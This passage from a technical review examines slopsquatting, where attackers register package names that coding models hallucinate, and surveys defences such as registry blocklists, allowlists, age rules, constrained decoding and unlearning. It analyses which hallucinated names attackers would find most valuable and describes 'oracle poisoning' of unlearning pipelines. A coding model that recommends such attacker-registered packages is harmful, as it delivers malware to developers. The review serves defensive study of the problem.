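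All of these claims came from fixed datasets. When one model checks another's package recommendation, it judges a name that was plausible enough for the other model to generate, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated in that situation.

### Recognising a name and producing it

An older result from Spracklen and colleagues seems more encouraging. They took real and fabricated package names from the models' output and asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek 6.7B correctly classified more than 75 percent of the names from their own output, and they did about as well on names from other models. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision and recall of 0.89 on its own names and 0.91 on the others. CodeLlama 7B did worse because it classified most names as valid.

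A model can invent a package name and then reject it when asked whether it exists, because the two tasks are different. When writing an install command, the model has to supply some name and favours the one that best fits the task, so a false name can appear simply because every alternative is less likely. A direct question lets the model say no, and it can base its answer on whether the name resembles packages from its training text. For example, a name might have a 60 percent chance of appearing in the install command even though the model would call it valid only 20 percent of the time.

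Raj and Sahu saw a similar gap in a much smaller test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten requests that each mentioned a fabricated package, and it used the exact name in only one case. It substituted real packages in six cases, and in the other three a similar name that their detector also flagged as suspect. Yet in their retry experiment, the same model often kept naming suspect packages that it had introduced itself.

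However, the wording of the request matters. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models went along with most requests that assumed a nonexistent Python module was real. Asking whether a name is valid makes a model more likely to reject it than asking the model to use the package.

Two models can also be good at recognising false names and still accept many of the same ones. If each accepts 20 percent of false names and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept the same 8.8 percent (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16). That is close to the rates Gorbett and colleagues measured.

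Overall accuracy also does not show which names a model fails to recognise. Suppose a checker rejects 90 percent of the names that only one model produces (these were 81 percent of the distinct false names in the 2024 study) but only 20 percent of those that several models produce. It would still reject 77 percent of all the distinct false names, but accept most of the shared ones. Spracklen and colleagues do not report recognition rates by the number of models that produced a name, so their result cannot rule this out.

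False alarms are another limitation. If 3.59 percent of the packages GPT-4 Turbo recommends are fabricated, and it rejects 89 percent of fabricated names but also 11 percent of real ones, only about 23 percent of the names it rejects will be fabricated. A developer who gets about three false alarms for every correct warning may start to ignore all the warnings.

### The names that get through

The two kinds of comparison fail on different names:

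| False name | Sampling one model | Asking a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, from one model | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| Repeated, from one model | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| Scattered, from several models | Usually catches it | May miss it |
| Repeated, from several models | Misses it | May miss it |

The names in the last row are also the most useful to an attacker. A name gets more installs when a model repeats it and when other models also produce it. Both also make the name harder to detect, because repetition lowers its semantic entropy and sharing makes it less surprising to a second model.

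Sampling can considerably widen the gap between persistent and occasional names. A detector might, for example, warn the developer unless at least nine of ten new samples repeat the name in the original answer. The most persistent names in the ten-rerun test had about a 97 percent chance of appearing again.

| Chance of the name in each answer | Chance that it passes the detector | Answers that contain it without a warning |
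|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 74% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Without the detector, developers would see the 97 percent name about twice as often as the 50 percent name, but among answers without a warning, they would see it about 170 times as often. The detector would still reduce the number of false names that reach developers, but persistent names would account for nearly all of the remaining danger.

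It is less clear how many shared names a second model would miss. All five of Churilov's models produced the same 104 fabricated names when writing code, but they might not call those names valid if asked directly. Asking each model whether each name is a real package, with real packages of similar popularity mixed in, would settle this. Comparing the models' answers could not expose any fabricated name that all five called valid.

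## Blocking names, checking installs and retraining models

Comparing answers misses false names that models repeat and share. These names are also the easiest to collect in advance, and a registry with a list of them can stop anyone from publishing under them. This defence works only if fabrications recur, while controls on installation can also stop a name that a model has never produced before. Retraining depends on recurrence less than blocking names does but more than installation controls do, because it starts from the false names that appear when developers sample the model.

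### Blocking names at the registry

PyPI already refuses some names. According to the registry's help page, quoted in *PEP 752*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a new project can't have the name of a module in Python's standard library, a name confusingly similar to an existing project's, or a name that PyPI's administrators have prohibited. They prohibited requirements.txt, for example, because people who mistype a common install command would otherwise install whatever package had that name. Administrators could also prohibit names that models repeatedly hallucinate.

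After Churilov disclosed the names in April 2026, PyPI's security team told him that its prohibited names and its rules for treating different spellings as the same name already blocked all but 41 of the Python names, but did not say which 41 were open. He could not get a similar answer from npm, whose security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, so the security company Socket reviewed the 18 JavaScript names. It ruled out six: the four Ember names, a package that already existed, and a name that npm held with a placeholder. Churilov does not report whether either registry then blocked the names that were still open.

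A short blocklist would help much more on PyPI than on npm. This table, based on the corrected list, shows how many of the 6,363 false mentions in Churilov's data each block would have covered.

| Names blocked | False mentions covered |
|---|---|
| 12 universal npm names outside Ember's namespace | 61 (1%) |
| 88 universal PyPI names | 2,490 (39%) |
| All 2,282 false names in the study | 6,363 (100%) |

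The real gain on PyPI would be below 39 percent, because the registry already refuses some of the 88.

The last row covers only the answers used to build the list. Turing's method uses the share of false mentions whose names occurred only once to estimate the share in new answers whose names would be missing from the list. The 128 names from exactly four models account for at least 512 mentions, which leaves at most 3,152 for the 2,050 names from one to three models. At least 948 of those names must have appeared only once, so single mentions make up at least 15 percent of all false mentions. In new answers to similar prompts, at least about 15 percent of false mentions would therefore be names missing from the full list. The share would be higher for different kinds of prompts or newer models, so a registry would have to keep sampling.

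Blocking also inconveniences people who want a name for a real project. In about six months, people published packages under 25 of the 2,282 names, and one of those packages contained malware. Blocking the whole list would have turned away about one publisher a week, and the registries could have let people with a genuine project appeal.

A registry can predict some likely targets without sampling a model by listing the commands that its packages install. These commands need not match the packages' names, and the false name huggingface-cli arose from such a mismatch. In mid-2025, a group of new accounts created 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), the project names may have come from the commands that popular packages install. The administrators first heard of the problem from a user whose model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended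 a project that did not exist.

Volunteers sometimes reserve names themselves. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one volunteer described an effort to protect package names beginning with "mcp-", a common prefix for tools that connect models to other software. One reply advised asking PyPI to prohibit the names instead, and another argued that the people using the models were responsible for invented names.

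Prohibiting a name is safer than reserving it with a harmless placeholder package. When a registry prohibits a name, the install command still fails and the developer learns that something is wrong. A placeholder makes the command succeed, and any tool that checks whether the package exists will accept the name. The placeholder also stays harmless only while its publisher keeps control of the account. However, anyone can publish one without waiting for the registry to act.

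### Publishing the list or withholding it

Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts and a script that runs the whole experiment, but they share their list of false names only with verified researchers. An attacker with a modest budget for queries can therefore build a similar list, so withholding the names may deter only casual attackers.

Churilov's experience shows that publication is hard to undo. He removed the leaked list from his repository's history in November 2026, but a copy that someone else made in July is still online. He also compared published and unpublished names and found no increase in registrations, but the comparison could have missed a large one.

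A registry can block hallucinated package names using a private list. The best argument for publishing the list is that companies and makers of coding tools would need it to block the names themselves. But publishing names that can still be registered gives attackers a ready-made list, while most developers will never see it. Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by first reporting the names privately to the registry and then publishing only those it has prohibited, which outsiders can no longer register.

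### Checking that a package exists

Checking whether a package name exists in the registry blocks only installs that would have failed anyway, because a hallucinated name passes the check once an attacker registers it. Spracklen and colleagues reject filtering against a registry's list for this reason. The check can still catch a hallucinated name before someone copies it into documentation, where it could reach other people and agents.

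Raj and Sahu added a second check to their coding assistant to examine the records of packages that exist. The check's classifier uses ten features, but two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, provide 82 percent of the signal. A handwritten rule using those two features did as well as the classifier, though each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 false names.

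Neither feature would stop a careful attacker. Anyone can add a GitHub link, and PyPI's public data lists no maintainers for most projects, including legitimate ones. Raj and Sahu did not test packages with convincing records. They expect the check to flag new legitimate packages for months, because these have little history.

False alarms were a serious problem in early versions of the assistant. The first version failed to find an acceptable answer for 79 percent of prompts, mainly because it mistook ordinary words and module names for packages. Better extraction and a table of 24 modules whose names differ from their packages' names reduced this to 29 percent. The assistant checks the table only if PyPI has no package with the module's name. If it checked the table first, an attacker could register a malicious package under the module's name, and the assistant would accept it because the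 name is in the table.

Warnings about names that resemble popular packages have a similar drawback. A participant in another forum thread, *Typo squatting on PyPI*, objects that such checks are easy to suggest, but someone else would have to deal with the inevitable false alarms, including complaints from developers whose packages triggered a warning.

### Limiting what developers and agents can install

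An approved list is stricter than an existence check. The installer accepts only packages that a company has reviewed, so it rejects a newly registered false name, however plausible, whether or not the name has appeared before. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists more effective than existence checks, but blunt and in need of constant updating. They work better for a company whose projects use the same few hundred packages than for a researcher who needs a new one every week.

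A minimum-age rule, such as the minimumReleaseAge setting in the package manager pnpm, rejects packages or versions published too recently. The delay gives scanners time to find malware before anyone installs it. If scanners had a 10 percent chance of finding a malicious package each day, it would go undetected for a week 48 percent of the time and for 30 days only 4 percent of the time. The rule is weaker against false names that a model keeps recommending, because an attacker can register one and wait until the package is old enough to be installed.

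Age rules can also delay security fixes. *YUL* (2026) found that coding agents already chose an outdated package version in 29 percent of runs with Opus and 39 percent with DeepSeek. To guard against slopsquatting, an installer could check when a package first appeared, delaying new packages while accepting new versions of established ones. This would not protect against an attacker who took over an established package.

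A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum of the package's contents. It ensures that later installs fetch the same files, including any attacker's package that an agent has already added. It helps against slopsquatting mainly by making additions visible. The npm ci command installs only what the lockfile lists, and stops if the project's list of dependencies doesn't match it, so a team can require somebody to review every change to the lockfile before the automated build uses it.

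Isolation limits the damage if a malicious package gets through. In *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding* (2025), Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro recommends installing AI-suggested packages in a temporary container, restricting its network access to approved addresses, and deleting the container after each run. It should hold no passwords or access tokens, since many attackers want to steal these. Isolation does not make the package itself safe, so a developer who later moves the finished program to a company server moves the malicious package too.

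A person asked to approve an install needs to see more than the package's name, because fabricated names look plausible. Showing the date the package was first published and a link to it from the real project's website would help much more. Asking too often would also lead people to approve requests without reading them. In the month of logs that Schipper checked, his agents proposed 121 install commands for 34 packages. Asking only the first time each package was proposed would have interrupted him at most 34 times.

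### Making agents search before they install

Agents mostly got GitHub addresses wrong when they skipped the web search. Spira and colleagues suggest giving agents examples of plans that begin with a search, watching for requests to clone or install something, and changing the download tool so that it will not run until the agent has searched. The last measure is the most reliable because it does not leave the search up to the model.

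They also suggest that platforms make every project name unique. On GitHub, this would stop a model from pairing a real project's name with the wrong owner, but it would also prevent people from keeping their own copies under the same name. Package registries already require unique names and are still open to slopsquatting, because a model can invent a name that nobody has registered.

Trend Micro, which sells security products, tested whether tools such as web search reduce the number of false package names. It generated 100 web-programming tasks and gave them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then ran the ten tasks that had produced the most false names in three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex produced roughly half as many false names as the models alone. Cursor, with added tools for consulting documentation, breaking down tasks and searching the web, produced the fewest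 but still produced some.

These results probably exaggerate the benefit. Park picked the ten tasks on which the models had done worst. Bad results are usually partly chance, so a second run would tend to look better even without new tools. The tasks also asked for libraries that did not exist. In the five agent failures that Park prints, eight of the 11 false names came from the task itself. The test therefore mostly measured whether agents would question a false request, rather than how often they invented names themselves.

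Two of the other three names belonged to JavaScript packages that Cursor had listed for a Python project. Park attributes such errors to search results that mix programming languages. Looking up the names on PyPI would have exposed these errors only while nobody had registered the names there. Searching for the project's official installation instructions is safer than searching for the package name, which can lead straight to an attacker's page.

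### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Other defences try to stop the model from producing false names. Spracklen and colleagues tested three of them on two models from 2023, DeepSeek 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

For retrieval, the team built a database of 65,000 statements matching PyPI's 20,000 most popular packages to questions they could help answer, and added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. For self-checking, the model judged whether the packages it had named were valid, and tried again up to five times if it rejected any. For fine-tuning, the team trained each model further on answers from the earlier experiments, leaving out any that contained false package names.

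| | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to call every name valid. Fine-tuning reduced false package names the most but damaged the models' programming ability. On a standard test, DeepSeek's share of correct programs fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent and CodeLlama's from 19.6 to 16.4 percent. Few developers would accept a loss as large as DeepSeek's.

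Retrieval did less well in later tests by Djire and colleagues, lowering the fabrication rate in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. They also measured whether the recommended packages suited the task, since a model can avoid false names by recommending nothing. Greedy decoding gave the best average balance between avoiding fabricated names and recommending suitable packages. When the prompts contained fabricated names, however, fabrication rates rose by as much as 45 percentage points, and retrieval and self-checking did better than any method that only changed how the model chose tokens.

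For Rust, Zheng and colleagues gave models the five most relevant crates from the 10,000 most downloaded, along with a list of standard modules that models often mistake for crates. They tested self-checking separately, with up to three retries.

| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.92% | 19.28% | 20.07% |
| Retrieval | 20.00% | 18.32% | 20.41% |
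| Self-checking | 18.66% | 17.06% | 17.76% |

The effects may look small partly because neither defence can correct the study's probable errors in extracting crate names.

None of these defences requires a false name to recur, but repetition affects how much they reduce the danger. Retrying is least likely to help when the model produces the same false name almost every time. If a defence mainly removes names that rarely recur, the fabrication rate can fall sharply while the repeated names, which are the most useful to an attacker, remain. These studies report only overall rates, so they do not show whether this happened.

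### Restricting the model to listed names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from writing a package name in an install command unless the name is on a list. Once the software detects the start of an install command, it removes, at each step, every token that could not lead to a listed name, and it lets the name end only when it matches an entry exactly. In tests on five models, this reduced the rate of false names to zero and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer.

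How well blocking works depends on the list of allowed names. A copy of the registry will include any hallucinated names that attackers registered before the copy was made. An approved list avoids this, but then the model can't recommend packages that aren't on it.

The restriction can also turn a false name into a real but unsuitable one. Suppose the only names on the list that begin with "flask" are flask, flask-login and flask-mail. A model that has written "flask-" while inventing a name for a payment package must finish with "login" or "mail", although neither package handles payments. If the list is a full copy of PyPI, the nearest permitted ending might belong to an obscure or malicious package. A model that never names a nonexistent package can therefore still recommend a wrong or unsafe one.

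### Unlearning false names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to remove false names without the damage that fine-tuning had caused. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a set of programming prompts and lists the packages it would use.
2. Software checks each package against a copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the false names less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
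4. When a prompt stops producing false names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

If r is a false name's new probability divided by its original probability, the training penalty for that name simplifies to

ln(1 + r^β)

where β controls the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the penalty falls from 0.69 when the probability is unchanged to 0.10 when it is a tenth of the original. It then levels off near zero, so training has little reason to keep changing the model once the name is rare. Older methods, which simply maximise the model's error on unwanted text, have no such limit and can ruin its other abilities.

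The team tested the method on two DeepSeek models and also tested each half of the training objective separately. The table shows the fabrication rate and the average score on four programming tests.

| Training | 7B: false names | 7B: programming | 16B: false names | 16B: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Reinforce real names only | 12.1% | 68.1% | 24.1% | 64.0% |
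| Suppress false names only | 12.4% | 68.7% | 7.1% | 62.0% |
| Both | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

The full method cut the smaller model's fabrication rate by 88 percent with no loss of programming ability, and the larger model's by 78 percent with a loss of about four points. But the training set contained only 20 prompts, which the team chose because they produced many false names, and the 40 test prompts were new wordings of the same 20 tasks. The improvement therefore survives rewording, which matters because users don't repeat an attacker's exact question, but the study didn't test whether it extends to other tasks.

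The method has a serious weakness: once an attacker registers a false name, the software in the second step counts it as real, and training makes the model recommend it more often. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning and warns that nothing in the process would reveal it. Only about 1 percent of Churilov's false names became packages within six months, so poisoning would be rare for an average name. But an attacker would choose names that the model produces often, which are also the ones most likely to turn up during training.

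The team recommends using a copy of the registry checked for malicious registrations. An older copy would exclude recent attacks, but it would also teach the model to avoid new legitimate packages. Other methods that rely on a registry to identify real names have the same problem. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, for example, describes adjusting a model to keep the valid packages in its answers and suppress the rest. Retrieval from a list of popular packages is less vulnerable, although attackers can inflate download counts.

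### Lowering the temperature

A low temperature removes false names that come from unlikely tokens, but makes the remaining ones easier to predict. Whether this helps an attacker depends on how many names they register.

Suppose developers send a model one request for each of 100 tasks. At a temperature of 1, the model gives one of three names for each task, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. On 90 tasks, the most likely name is real and the other two are false. On the other ten, the most likely name is false and the other two are real. All the false names are different. The table shows how many requests an attacker could reach by registering the most frequent false names.

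| False names registered | Requests reached at T = 1 | Requests reached with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 32% | 10% |
| 190 (all of them) | 50% | 10% |

Greedy decoding doubles the reach of an attacker who registers only ten names, but an attacker who registers all 190 loses four fifths of their reach. Registration is free, so the second attacker is the more realistic threat, and a low temperature would help overall in this example. A low temperature would make things worse with a model like the smaller DeepSeek-Coder, whose most probable names were false more often.

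Low temperatures also make blocking easier. If the registry prohibited the ten false names that are the top answers to their tasks, greedy decoding would leave no false names for an attacker to register, while at a temperature of 1 the other 180 would still appear in 45 percent of answers. Predictable errors therefore help either the registry or the attacker, depending on who acts first. The registry gains this advantage only if the maker of the coding tool can set the temperature, which many reasoning models do not allow.

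### Mixing models and varying their answers

Developers could also make attacks harder by not all using the same model. Suppose five models each give a different false name in half of their answers to the same question. If everyone uses one model, an attacker who registers its false name reaches half of the requests. If users are spread evenly over all five, one registration reaches only 10 percent, and the attacker has to find and register all five names to reach half.

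Spreading users across models limits the damage from any single malicious package. It may also make a campaign easier to notice, since a registry can look for accounts that publish many similar packages at once. But it doesn't protect against a name that all five models invent, and it increases the danger if some users move to a model that fabricates names more often.

Randomly varying one model's prompt or temperature has much the same effect. Each false name appears less often, but new ones may take its place. A block list is then less effective too, because the registry has to find and block more names to prevent the same number of bad installs.

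A second model reduces the total risk only if the tool uses it to reject or replace the first model's false names, rather than just sending some users to each model. Raj and Sahu recommend a fallback model from a different family, because their same-family fallback failed on most of the prompts it received. A fallback from a different family would still not help when both models produce the same false name and the checker accepts it.
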